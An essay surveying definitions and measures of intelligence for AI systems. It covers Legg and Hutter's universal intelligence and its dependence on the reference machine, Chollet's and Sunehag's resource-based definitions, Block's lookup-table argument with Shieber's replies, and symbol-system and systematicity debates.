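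Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how large the effect can be. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. In their version, later rewards count for less, and the agent's value in each environment lies between 0 and 1. They construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. They then choose a new reference machine that gives this environment, say, 99 per cent of the weight. AIXI, still built for the old machine, now scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

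In another construction, they choose an unfavorable reference machine for AIXI itself. They pick any computable policy and give a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once it deviates. As long as AIXI expects a reasonable reward from the policy, it never deviates, so it never discovers whether deviating would really end its rewards. It follows that on some reference machine, the policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Likewise, an AIXI built for a bad machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an ordinary one.

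### Fixing the machine or accepting a relative measure

One response is to fix a single natural reference machine. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting how many states and symbols the machine may have. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to define a natural one. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the ranking required a stable probability distribution over machines, and none exists.

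Another idea is to require short translators between the chosen machine and some standard one. According to Leike and Hutter, this only moves the problem to the choice of standard. The requirement also might not exclude much. With the tolerance in their construction set at 0.01, an ordinary machine's programs need at most about seven extra bits to run on the bad machine. The translator in the other direction has to include the favoured policy, but a policy of doing nothing has a very short description.

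Any ranking of agents across all computable environments needs weights. Without them, one agent could be called more intelligent than another if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some, but Leike and Hutter proved that this ranks no agent above any other. Wherever two policies first choose different actions, some computable environment rewards one choice forever and punishes the other, and another environment does the reverse.

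The alternative is to accept that the measure is relative. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice" of machine. This is a loss, since the measure's inventors described it as objective, but it doesn't make the scores a matter of opinion. Once someone has chosen the weights, just as someone has to choose which variable to record in a test for control, the resulting ranking is a fact about the agents.

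Accepting this also lets people argue about the weights directly, and there are good reasons to question weights based on program length. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the remaining few determine nearly all of an agent's score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. For someone who wants to know how well a system would do in a hospital or a law office, weights based on the work people do there would be much more informative than weights based on program length.

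### Human performance as the yardstick

Legg and Hutter were unsure how well a human would score on their measure. Much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, so they thought it possible that some learning algorithms would score higher than people. If nobody knows the human score, the measure is of little help in deciding whether a machine has human-level intelligence.

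In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented a more practical framework in *Levels of AGI* (artificial general intelligence). Its first principle is to judge a system by its capabilities, not its processes. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of defining AGI, the framework separates performance from generality and adds autonomy as a third dimension. The performance levels rise from emerging through competent, expert and virtuoso to superhuman, and are tied to percentiles of human performance. A system can be rated on a narrow set of tasks or across a general range. A chess engine that beats every human player can therefore be superhuman in a narrow domain while having little or no general intelligence, whereas Υ would give it a single low number.

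*Levels of AGI* lists requirements that a future set of benchmarks would have to meet but doesn't supply the set. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also notes that no established procedure determines how the levels or benchmarks would be revised. The choice of benchmarks matters for the same reason that the choice of reference machine matters to Υ. If one system is better at programming and another at giving medical advice, their ranking may depend on how many tasks of each kind the set contains. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a successor to Google DeepMind's framework, sets out a range of cognitive abilities and a way to evaluate AI systems on them against human ability.

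On this approach, a system that matched people across a suitably wide range of tasks would have human-level intelligence, even if it worked nothing like a brain. Someone who accepts this approach can still object that the tasks were too narrow or too familiar. Many people would also doubt that the system had human-level intelligence if it needed far more built-in knowledge, practice or computation than people do. A definition based only on performance leaves out these resources, so some researchers have proposed definitions that take them into account.

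### Counting knowledge and practice

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a scope of tasks, relative to its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience and how difficult it is to generalise from that experience to the tasks. Skill at a task is not enough to show intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill by supplying unlimited priors or practice, and the resulting system may be useless at anything else.

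For example, suppose two people who know no Spanish or related language take the same thirty lessons, and afterwards only one of them can hold a conversation. On Chollet's definition, that person has shown more intelligence within this scope. A woman who speaks Spanish because she grew up in Madrid has more skill than either, but we can infer little about her intelligence from that skill.

Υ partly reflects how much practice an agent needs. An agent's score accumulates while it is still learning about each environment, so a slow learner loses reward. Legg and Hutter remark that a fast learner could be called "data efficient". But Υ doesn't adjust for what the agent knew at the start. An agent whose designers had built in the best strategy for a million simple environments would get full credit for all of them.

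Chollet's definition still ignores how a system works, but it makes intelligence depend on the system's history. Suppose two chess programs start with the same knowledge and end up playing identically, but one learned from ten thousand games and the other from ten million. By Chollet's definition, they differ in intelligence, at least for learning chess, but watching them play now would not show which has more. Testers can reduce this problem by using tasks that nobody knew in advance and that require only knowledge all the contestants share. Chollet therefore recommends comparing general AI systems with people assuming similar priors for both.

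*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, questions whether skill-acquisition efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, though it accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's example of the rat concerns brain size, so it isn't a stronger objection. People think less of someone's intelligence if that person needs fifty lessons where others need one, but not usually because of the size of their brain.

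Ordinary usage may not settle the matter. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that when scientists replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one, the new concept can't be judged correct or incorrect, only more or less satisfactory. It should be similar enough to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. The everyday concept of a fish once covered whales, and zoologists adopted a narrower concept because it was more useful. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies Carnap's criteria to six definitions of intelligence, including reward maximisation and learning efficiency, and prefers one based on predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions. By the same criteria, it would be reasonable to keep both of the earlier concepts. An employer choosing a system for a known job mostly needs to know how well it performs, but learning efficiency matters more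 if the job will change unpredictably.

### Counting computation

Chollet's definition concerns the resources a system needs to acquire a skill, whereas *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) concerns the resources it needs to use one. A system's *grasp* of a task consists of the performance levels it can reach at each budget of work, measured as counted computation, with a fixed limit on how much extra information it may receive. Let w(q) be the least work the system needs to reach performance level q, given the most helpful input within that limit. The system's grasp at budget b is then the set of all levels q for which w(q) is no more than b.

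The limit on information is necessary because a hint can reduce the work a system has to do. Suppose a program searches for a secret string of 20 binary digits by testing every possibility in order, and the right string comes last. Without a hint, the search takes 1,048,576 tests. With the first 10 digits supplied, it takes 1,024, and with all 20 it takes one. A comparison between two systems would mean little if one had received a longer hint.

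One system's grasp dominates another's if it can match every level of performance the other reaches, with no more work. If one chess program plays better than another after a second of computation but worse after an hour, neither dominates. Sunehag therefore doesn't need to combine all tasks into one number, but many pairs of systems can't be ranked as a result. Someone still has to choose the tasks. If the family included every conceivable task, presumably very few pairs could be ranked, for much the same reason that no policy beats another in every computable environment.

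Sunehag uses *grind* for success achieved through a large amount of work despite low grasp. He describes a September 2026 report by OpenAI that about 10,000 of its agents had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 88 hours. A measure of pure performance would not count this work. In Sunehag's terms, the result shows what the system could achieve with a very large amount of work, but not what it could achieve with a small amount. To judge its grasp, we would need to know how much work another system would need for the same problem.

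Legg and Hutter argue that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence is either wrong or superfluous, because if resources really are limited, the limits apply to every agent anyway. But in their framework the environment doesn't advance until the agent acts, so an agent never loses reward by computing slowly. Υ therefore gives the same score to two agents that always act identically, even if one uses far more time or energy, a difference that matters a great deal when either is limited.

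### A system with a huge stored table

The definitions give strikingly different results for a system that relies on stored answers. Suppose one program multiplies three-digit numbers by the method taught in schools, which takes it about 20 steps. Another finds the answer in one step in a stored table of all 810,000 products. (The step counts are invented.)

| Definition | The table program compared with the school method, on three-digit numbers | Reason |
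|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Equal | Both are always right |
| *Levels of AGI* | Equal | Both match the same human percentile |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Much lower | Somebody had to supply 810,000 answers |
| Grasp | Higher | It needs one step instead of 20 |

The last result follows because Sunehag counts stored results, such as a chess engine's table of endgame positions, as part of the system's state, and the work they save improves its grasp. This may be surprising in a definition meant to distinguish grasp from grind. He treats the work of building the table separately, as *acquisition depth*, the least work needed to produce a system with the required capability when outside information is tightly limited. He relates Chollet's definition to this quantity, not to grasp. Filling the multiplication table by the school method would take 16.2 million steps. Each use saves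 19 steps, so the table would have to be used for about 853,000 multiplications to save as many steps as filling it took.

With four-digit numbers, the table program cannot answer, while the school method needs only a few more steps. The school method now does better on all four definitions, including the two that consider only performance. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) reports the same effect in a toy simulation, which compares an agent that has learned which of two signals matters with one that has memorised the right action for every combination of signals. In training, both are right every time. Across 1,000 environments with varying numbers of irrelevant signals, the first agent succeeds in all and the second in 54 per cent. Djordjevic takes this as support for including useful internal structure in the definition of intelligence. However, the simulation also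 shows that a broad enough performance test can reveal that an agent relies on a small table, without anyone examining its internal structure.

A large enough lookup table would pass even the broad test. Leike and Hutter prove that a table of the best agent's actions for the first k steps can come as close as one likes to that agent's score if k is large enough. If each step's reward counts for 5 per cent less than the previous step's, a table covering the first 100 steps comes within 0.006 of that score. Even if the agent could receive only two different signals at each step, this table would need more than 10³⁰ entries, so nobody could build it. Block's machine is also a lookup table of this kind. Legg and Hutter accept the implication of their definition that such a machine would be highly intelligent if it really performed that well, however absurd its workings.

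## The case that internal processing matters

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block reaches the opposite verdict to Legg and Hutter, using his lookup table to argue that behaviour can never be enough for intelligence. "Psychologism" is his name for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. By "intelligent" Block means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than other people.

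### Block's argument

Block starts from a possible definition of intelligence as passing the test that Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He fixes several faults in this definition before trying to refute it, so that nobody can blame its failure on careless wording.

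- A machine might pass by luck, and an intelligent one might fail by accident. The definition should therefore refer to a disposition to pass, not to a single result.
- Judges are unreliable. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block drops the judge and supposes that someone could define a "sensible" reply without relying on the idea of intelligence. He doubts that anyone could, so this is a large concession.
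- A paralysed person, or one who pretends to be stupid, has no disposition to reply sensibly but is still intelligent. Block replaces the disposition with a capacity.

The repaired definition is that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever. It avoids the objections that defeated behaviourism about pain, partly because it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. Block's argument against it has four steps:

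1. If the definition is correct, anything with this capacity is intelligent.
2. A machine that stored every sensible conversation of a given length would have the capacity.
3. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
4. The definition is therefore wrong, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

The second step relies on the fact that people can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. Some of these strings read as conversations in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. Suppose a large team of programmers lists all of these conversations, perhaps by imagining what Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and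 types the fourth sentence of one of them.

Such a machine would seem to learn. If the judge types "My cat's name is Basil" and asks for the name forty minutes later, the strings that match the conversation so far will normally continue with "Basil". If the judge had typed "Felix", the machine would answer "Felix", from different strings. The programmers provided for each case separately, and nothing in the machine connects the two.

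To support the third step, Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies that someone else thought up. But a radio works only while an intelligent person at the other end is listening to the questions. The machine's programmers finished their work before the conversation began, so the machine has the capacity by itself, and it must count as intelligent under the definition.

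Block concludes only that at least one kind of processing cannot make behaviour intelligent. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but process information very differently, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. He extends the argument from conversation to behaviour in general. An intelligent creature's eyes could send its brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many such series are possible in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a suitable movement for each one and store the list in a robot.

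Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, a pioneer of AI, raised the basic objection before Block did, in a 1956 passage that Jack Copeland quotes in his introduction to Turing's paper. They imagined a machine with a "dictionary" that lists a response to every possible input, taking the history of earlier inputs into account. They pointed out that this machine would satisfy what they took to be Turing's definition of thinking but would not be thinking in the usual sense. Block's main addition is a version of the objection that works against a much better definition.

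### The size of the table

A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000^300, or 10^1200, strings of 300 words. Physicists usually estimate that the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms, which is about the number of possible strings of only 20 words.

The machine's storage could be reduced in several ways. It could store a single reply to each thing the judge might have typed, so that the number of possibilities depends only on the judge's words. Block also suggests limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. Real English is also far more predictable than a random string of words. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, uses an estimate of five bits of information per word, equivalent to choosing among 32 equally likely words each time.

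| What the table has to cover | Approximate number of cases |
|---|---|
| Any 300 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10^1200 |
| The judge's half of that conversation, with one reply stored for each case | 10^600 |
| Any 300 words of Basic English | 10^879 |
| 300 words of ordinary English, at five bits per word | 10^451 |

Block roughly estimates that an hour's conversation could go 10^1500 ways, based on 100 sentences with 10^15 meaningful possibilities for each. None of the ways to shrink the lookup table makes it anywhere near small enough to build.

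### If the machine could never exist

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because behaviourists were offering an analysis of what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes it. He also suggested that the machine might be physically possible, since the tapes might fit into a space the size of a human head if matter in some part of the universe were infinitely divisible. Shieber answers that modern physics limits how much information a region of space can hold, however finely its matter divides. Block, commenting online as NedBlock (2010), agreed that "of course the machine is impossible" and repeated that his point was conceptual.

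Copeland uses the same distinction to defend Turing, arguing that Turing offered a criterion for thinking rather than a definition. It may be true in our universe that anything that plays the imitation game well thinks, even if this would be false in a universe large enough to hold the lookup table.

Shieber (2015) goes further in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* and uses the machine's impossibility to defend a test of limited length. He calls memorisation the best argument against behavioural tests, so he sets out to show that a test can exclude it. He first supposes that a judge draws k conversations at random from all the possible ones, and that the machine being tested replies sensibly in at least three quarters of them. If it could manage less than half of all possible conversations, the chance of doing this well would be below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100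 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. The result is therefore strong evidence that the machine could manage at least half of all possible conversations, including ones that never took place.

The second step is to show that a lookup table for long conversations would need more memory than the universe could hold. A table that covers even half of all possible conversations doubles in size with every additional bit of conversation. Shieber uses a deliberately generous estimate that the universe can store at most 10^200 bits. A table would exceed this after about 670 bits of conversation, which is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could store 10^1200 bits, the limit would be about 800 words. A machine that reliably passes longer tests therefore cannot just be looking up its replies.

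*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) calculates that a lookup table whose memory filled the universe could pass a test of at most 36.6 seconds. The limit falls to 26.9 seconds under the more realistic assumption that signals must reach the memory and return during the test. A store with a radius of one mile, holding a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, would be enough for a test of 5.6 seconds, or about nineteen words.

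These figures assume that the judge's questions are unpredictable. Many people would open with the same few questions, and a table of likely exchanges could satisfy them for much longer. Block proposes combining a fairly small set of stored conversations with some of Weizenbaum's tricks. He thinks this hybrid might do as well as most people, who misread sentences and get bored during long tests. Shieber acknowledges part of the problem when he warns that a judge learns nothing about the machine's general capacity by keeping to topics its designers have prepared for. He claims to have shown only that Block's table cannot pass, not that everything that passes is intelligent.

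Shieber concedes Block's conceptual point and requires an intelligent system to reply sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Dennett had proposed a similar requirement, and Block answered that anyone who adopts it has accepted psychologism, because it restricts a system's internal processing. This seems right. On Shieber's account, behaviour is excellent evidence that a system meets the requirement, but the requirement concerns internal structure. Block can therefore be right about how to define intelligence even if Shieber is right about how to test for it.

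Block was less convincing when he argued that the amendment would still count some unintelligent machines as intelligent. He imagined a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body to work out what your fingers would type. It would not need an exponentially growing store, and he thought it was arguably not intelligent. But unlike a list of stored answers, it would have internal states that correspond in detail to those of your brain. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that he had gone too far in a closely related claim about a robot that simulates a person's psychology.

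### The intelligence of the builders

Another reply is that the machine's conversation does reveal intelligence, but the intelligence belongs to its programmers. Block agrees and thinks this supports his case, because a definition based on behaviour cannot distinguish a machine's own intelligence from that of its programmers.

The claim that a machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers could be made about any computer. Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* answers that biology and genes constrain people too, perhaps in much the same way. Block answers that a machine equipped to learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, just as ours is our own even though our parents helped produce it. If the lookup table produces a clever pun, a programmer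 had already thought of it as a reply to that exact conversation, but the designers of a chess engine need not have thought of any of the moves it uses to beat them.

Block gives the example of Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so they are really playing each other. Shieber wrote a six-line program that does the same with two Turing tests, passing each judge's messages to the other. Unlike the table, this program could easily exist, but it is a weaker counterexample because it cannot converse by itself and would fail if tested alone.

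Block attributes the table's lack of intelligence to its elementary processing, not to the fact that programmers wrote it. He says the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it arose by cosmic accident. Pruss (2024) describes another version in which nobody has to write the answers. Suppose there is a fact about what a particular woman, Alice, would say next at every point in every possible conversation of a couple of hours. Then a machine that holds all these answers is possible, whether or not anyone knows them.

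These versions may have no builders, which is a problem for anyone who defends a purely behavioural definition by crediting the machine's apparent intelligence to its builders. They could reply that such an accident is too improbable to matter, but that reply, much like the reply that the table is physically impossible, doesn't save a definition. Otherwise they have to explain what the accidental machine lacks, and Block thinks the explanation must mention how the machine works.

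### Accepting that the machine is intelligent

The remaining option is to deny the third step, perhaps by accusing Block of giving "intelligent" a new meaning, since we normally judge intelligence by what a person or animal can do. Block replies that, in ordinary usage, performance can already be misleading. People who learn how Jones plays stop thinking he is a genius, without changing the meaning of the word.

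Shieber explains the disagreement by asking whether intelligence is more like a cold or more like fluency in a language. Someone can have all the symptoms of a cold and be faking, because a cold requires a germ, but it would be silly to say that a man who has talked for an hour in perfect Italian is only faking fluency. Block's argument raises some doubt even about the fluency example. He imagines a person who understands only English but has memorised a stock of replies in Chinese. If the stock were complete, this person could converse perfectly without knowing what any of the sentences meant, and many people would hesitate to call that fluency.

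Block admits that he isn't sure what he would say if human brains turned out to work like his machine. If "intelligence" refers to whatever processing goes on in people, he would have to count the machine as intelligent. But he regards it as an empirical fact that people don't work this way. The evidence from cognitive psychology, though crude, is overwhelmingly against the idea that they do, and nobody recorded our replies in advance and put them in our heads.

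Block says that the machine lacks "richness" of information processing, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He argues that he doesn't need to define richness further, because we can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without having a better one. This is a fair defence of his counterexample, but it leaves him with no structural criterion that anyone could apply to a real system, such as one that combines stored answers with general rules.

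*AGI as Second Being* (Wang and Ji, 2025) objects that a purely functional definition would count elaborate lookup tables as intelligent. It therefore requires a system to generate new structures, coordinate them into reasons and sustain its identity over time. Its examples include a student who can explain why an answer is right and another who can explain why he changed his mind. A complete lookup table could give both explanations, so it would meet these conditions if observers judged them from conversation. If the conditions instead concern internal processing, we need to know which kinds of processing satisfy them.

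How much the verdict on the lookup table matters depends on what the definition is for. Block considers whether a behavioural definition could be a scientific replacement for the everyday concept, of the kind Carnap described, and answers that nobody had given any reason to expect it to be fruitful. Legg and Hutter could now point to the theory of ideal agents that uses their measure. An odd verdict about an impossible machine matters little for comparing the performance of machines that exist, but it matters much more to someone who wants to know whether a machine thinks, which is what Block was asking.

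### The parity of a bit string

A smaller example needs no impossible machine. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and otherwise 0. Here are three devices that find the parity of any 20-bit string:

- **A two-state machine** reads the bits one at a time. It starts in state 0, switches state whenever it reads a 1, and stays as it is when it reads a 0. Its final state is the answer. For the string 1011, its states are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1. The machine is *recurrent*, meaning that it applies the same rule to its own previous state at every step.
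- **A chain of 19 XOR gates** compares the bits in order. An XOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The first gate takes the first two bits, and each later gate takes the previous gate's output and the next bit.
- **A lookup table** stores an answer for each of the 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible strings. At one bit per answer, it takes up 128 kilobytes.

The devices give the same answer for every 20-bit string, so comparing those answers cannot tell them apart. If a 21st bit is added, only the two-state machine still works, because the chain has no place for the extra bit and the table has no entry for the longer string.

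| Device | What it needs to handle 21 bits | What it needs to handle 300 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Two-state machine | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| XOR chain | 1 more gate | 299 gates in all |
| Lookup table | 1,048,576 more entries | About 2 × 10^90 entries in all |

Knowing the structure also helps predict the effects of damage. If one table entry flips, the device gives one wrong answer in 1,048,576. If the output of any gate in the chain sticks at 0, half of the answers are wrong. The structure can also be evidence of a device's origin. Coin tosses would fill the table correctly with a probability of about 1 in 10^315,653, so something in its causal history almost certainly worked out the answers. The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant has made a similar point about lookup tables.

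A functionalist in the sense common in AI research, who cares only about performance, can accept all of this. The devices are equally capable on 20-bit strings but not on longer ones, and inspecting them is a quick way to discover this. The same may be true of trained neural networks that have equal scores but different internal structures.

Block makes a stronger claim, that internal processing matters even when no possible input would reveal a difference. The parity devices become a case of this kind if each is sealed in a box with 20 switches and a lamp that shows the answer. All three boxes then respond identically to every setting of the switches, but hardly anyone would say that the box containing the table only imitates a parity checker. "Parity checker" is a functional term, so Block needs a reason to treat "intelligent" differently. His reason is the intuition that the conversational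 table has no thoughts.

The two-state machine helps clarify another of Block's replies. A critic might object that his table passes only because the test has a fixed length, and that it would eventually run out if the judge chose the length at random. Block answers that people run out too, since no human could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. The critic can respond that human language mechanisms could go on indefinitely if people had unlimited memory and never got bored or died. Block concedes that this may be true but points out that the critic is now talking about internal mechanisms.

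The same goes for the claim that the two-state machine could handle a string of any length if its parts never wore out. An engineer can confirm this by examining the machine's rule, but no finite series of tests could establish it, because a table large enough to cover all the tests would have produced the same results.

### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment he published in 1980, imagines someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules for matching symbols, the person sends back answers that seem to come from a native speaker. The person still doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle concludes that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand it either. A common reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rule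 book and the person's notes.

Searle's argument concerns understanding, and he accepts that the room can do everything a Chinese speaker could do in such an exchange. He means the argument to apply to every program, however sophisticated. Block's argument excludes only processing as simple as searching a list, and he thinks some systems that manipulate symbols by rules are intelligent. If a program turned out to work out its replies instead of looking them up, Block would lose his reason for denying that it was intelligent. Searle thinks no discovery about a program could show that running it produces understanding, because he thinks understanding depends on causal powers that brains have and that running a program cannot provide.

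## Defining intelligence by components or by their organisation

Block did not specify which kinds of internal processing would make behaviour intelligent. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published five years before his article, the AI pioneers Newell and Simon named the components they thought every generally intelligent system must have: symbols, and processes that operate on them.

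### Symbol systems

A *physical symbol system* is a machine that stores symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into expressions. Its processes create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression *designates* a thing if, given the expression, the system can affect the thing or behave in ways that depend on it. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out.

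In a program that runs the lights in an office, the expression "lamp 3" designates a lamp if the program can use it to switch the lamp on or to check whether it is lit. The program interprets "switch off lamp 3" if, given that expression, it switches the lamp off. Newell and Simon add further requirements, such as room for an essentially unlimited number of expressions. General-purpose computers come close to meeting them all, but the three-part room controller doesn't, because it has no expressions to store or recombine.

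According to Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis, such machines have the "necessary and sufficient means" for general intelligence. The means are necessary because anything with general intelligence will turn out, when someone analyses it, to be a symbol system of this kind. They are sufficient because any large enough symbol system "can be organized further" until it shows general intelligence. The second claim is about potential, since a new laptop with no software has the required means but can't do much until someone organises its symbols into programs. So having the right components isn't enough even in this theory, which makes about as strong a claim for components as anyone has made.

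Newell and Simon measured a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve stated ends despite the variations and difficulties of its environment, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. They also said that people can recognise intelligent action by its effects. They treated the link between intelligence and symbol processing as a hypothesis rather than a definition. They compared this hypothesis to the doctrine that all living things consist of cells, and they accepted that it could be false.

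How much the hypothesis excludes depends on what counts as a symbol. If the 0s and 1s in a computer's memory count, the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that a digital machine can be intelligent. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* cites David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, who remark that on this reading only a dualist or a mystic would deny that a symbol system has sufficient means for intelligence. On a stricter reading, symbols have to stand for things like lamps and people, and it is unclear whether a language model qualifies. The computer running the model stores symbols for numbers and memory addresses, but training may not have produced anything inside the model that works like a symbol for a lamp.

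### The argument from systematicity

In the 1980s many researchers began to model the mind with networks of simple units. Each unit sums the signals it receives and passes a signal on through connections whose strengths, or weights, change as the network learns. This approach, called connectionism, is an ancestor of today's language models. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that such networks could not be the right account of thought unless they were built to work as symbol systems.

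Their evidence is that people's abilities come in related groups. Nobody who speaks English can say that John loves the girl but has no idea how to say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property *systematicity* and contrast it with learning a language from an enormous phrase book, where someone could learn any entry without learning the rest. The argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
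2. This needs an explanation, since the two abilities could in principle exist separately.
3. The explanation is that the two thoughts involve mental representations made of the same parts, just as the two sentences contain the same words.
4. Mental representations therefore have an internal structure of the kind that symbol systems have.

A system built this way also needs to store less. With 100 names, 20 verbs and one rule for combining them, a speaker can make 200,000 sentences of the form "John loves Mary", each of which would need its own entry in a phrase book.

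One connectionist proposal represented the thought that John loves the girl by switching on separate features for "John as the one who loves", "loves" and "the girl as the one loved". Fodor and Pylyshyn object that "John as the one who loves" would then have no more connection with "John as the one loved" than with any other feature, so the proposal wouldn't explain why people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They apply the same argument to animals without language. An animal without systematic thought might learn to choose a picture in which a square is larger than a triangle but be unable to learn the reverse, and they expect such animals to be rare.

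The argument is about explanation more than capability. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can be wired to produce virtually any pattern of outputs from any pattern of inputs, although this may take a great many units. A network could therefore handle both sentences about John, but they object that nothing about networks as such would make the two abilities go together. They also accept that a brain could be a network at the level of neurons and a symbol system at the level of thoughts, with the network merely implementing the symbol system.

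Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reply that the argument wrongly assumes that connectionists do without structured representations, when many had been trying to build them into networks. *Systematicity redux* sets out the dilemma this reply leads to. If connectionists can't explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate, and if they explain it by building a symbol system out of units, they offer no alternative. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several models proposed as ways out and says it was generally unclear whether they succeeded.

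The dilemma is less damaging to connectionism than it sounds, because symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. A programmer could give a symbol system a grammar in which only "John" may come before "loves". The system would have all the right components but could not form "the girl loves John". Systematicity comes from a general rule that applies to every noun phrase in either position, and such a rule is part of how a system is organised. A network that learned to treat noun phrases this way would explain systematicity equally well, whether or not anyone called its internal states symbols.

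### Missing modules and missing abilities

Yann LeCun, who helped to develop modern neural networks, has argued for years that language models lack components that human-level intelligence requires. In 2022 he proposed an architecture with separate modules for perceiving the world, predicting the consequences of actions, evaluating outcomes, holding short-term memories and choosing what to do.

LeCun's argument looks weaker as a claim about what language models can achieve than it did in 2022. If OpenAI's account of its Navier–Stokes proof is right, agents that work by generating text sustained a mathematical project for more than three days, which surely takes some form of planning and memory. LeCun could answer that mathematics is a poor test of whether a system can predict the physical world, or that the agents' messages to one another made up for a memory that each agent lacked. The first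 answer is fair, since a proof doesn't show that a system could run a kitchen. The second implies that something outside the model can do the job of a missing module. The proof also doesn't show whether LeCun's architecture would need less computation or data to reach the same level.

It is also hard to conclude that a system lacks an ability just because it has no module for it. A language model has no part labelled "world model", but training might still have produced something in its weights that does the same job. To show that it hasn't, researchers would have to test the model's predictions or examine its internal states.

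*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores how far an AI falls short of this using ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of research on how people's scores on different tests vary together.

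| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

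Later models have gone well beyond GPT-5, so the table is useful mainly for showing how the method works.

Hendrycks and colleagues test the ten abilities entirely by behaviour, although their term for them, "core cognitive components", suggests structure. To test long-term memory storage, for example, someone might ask the system to name a person it met the day before. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as constructs, meaning that psychologists infer an ability from performance on many tasks. Nobody can remove a person's working memory and test it separately, as an engineer can with a heater. The ten abilities are therefore capabilities rather than components, and the definition is functional, although it takes its categories from research on people.

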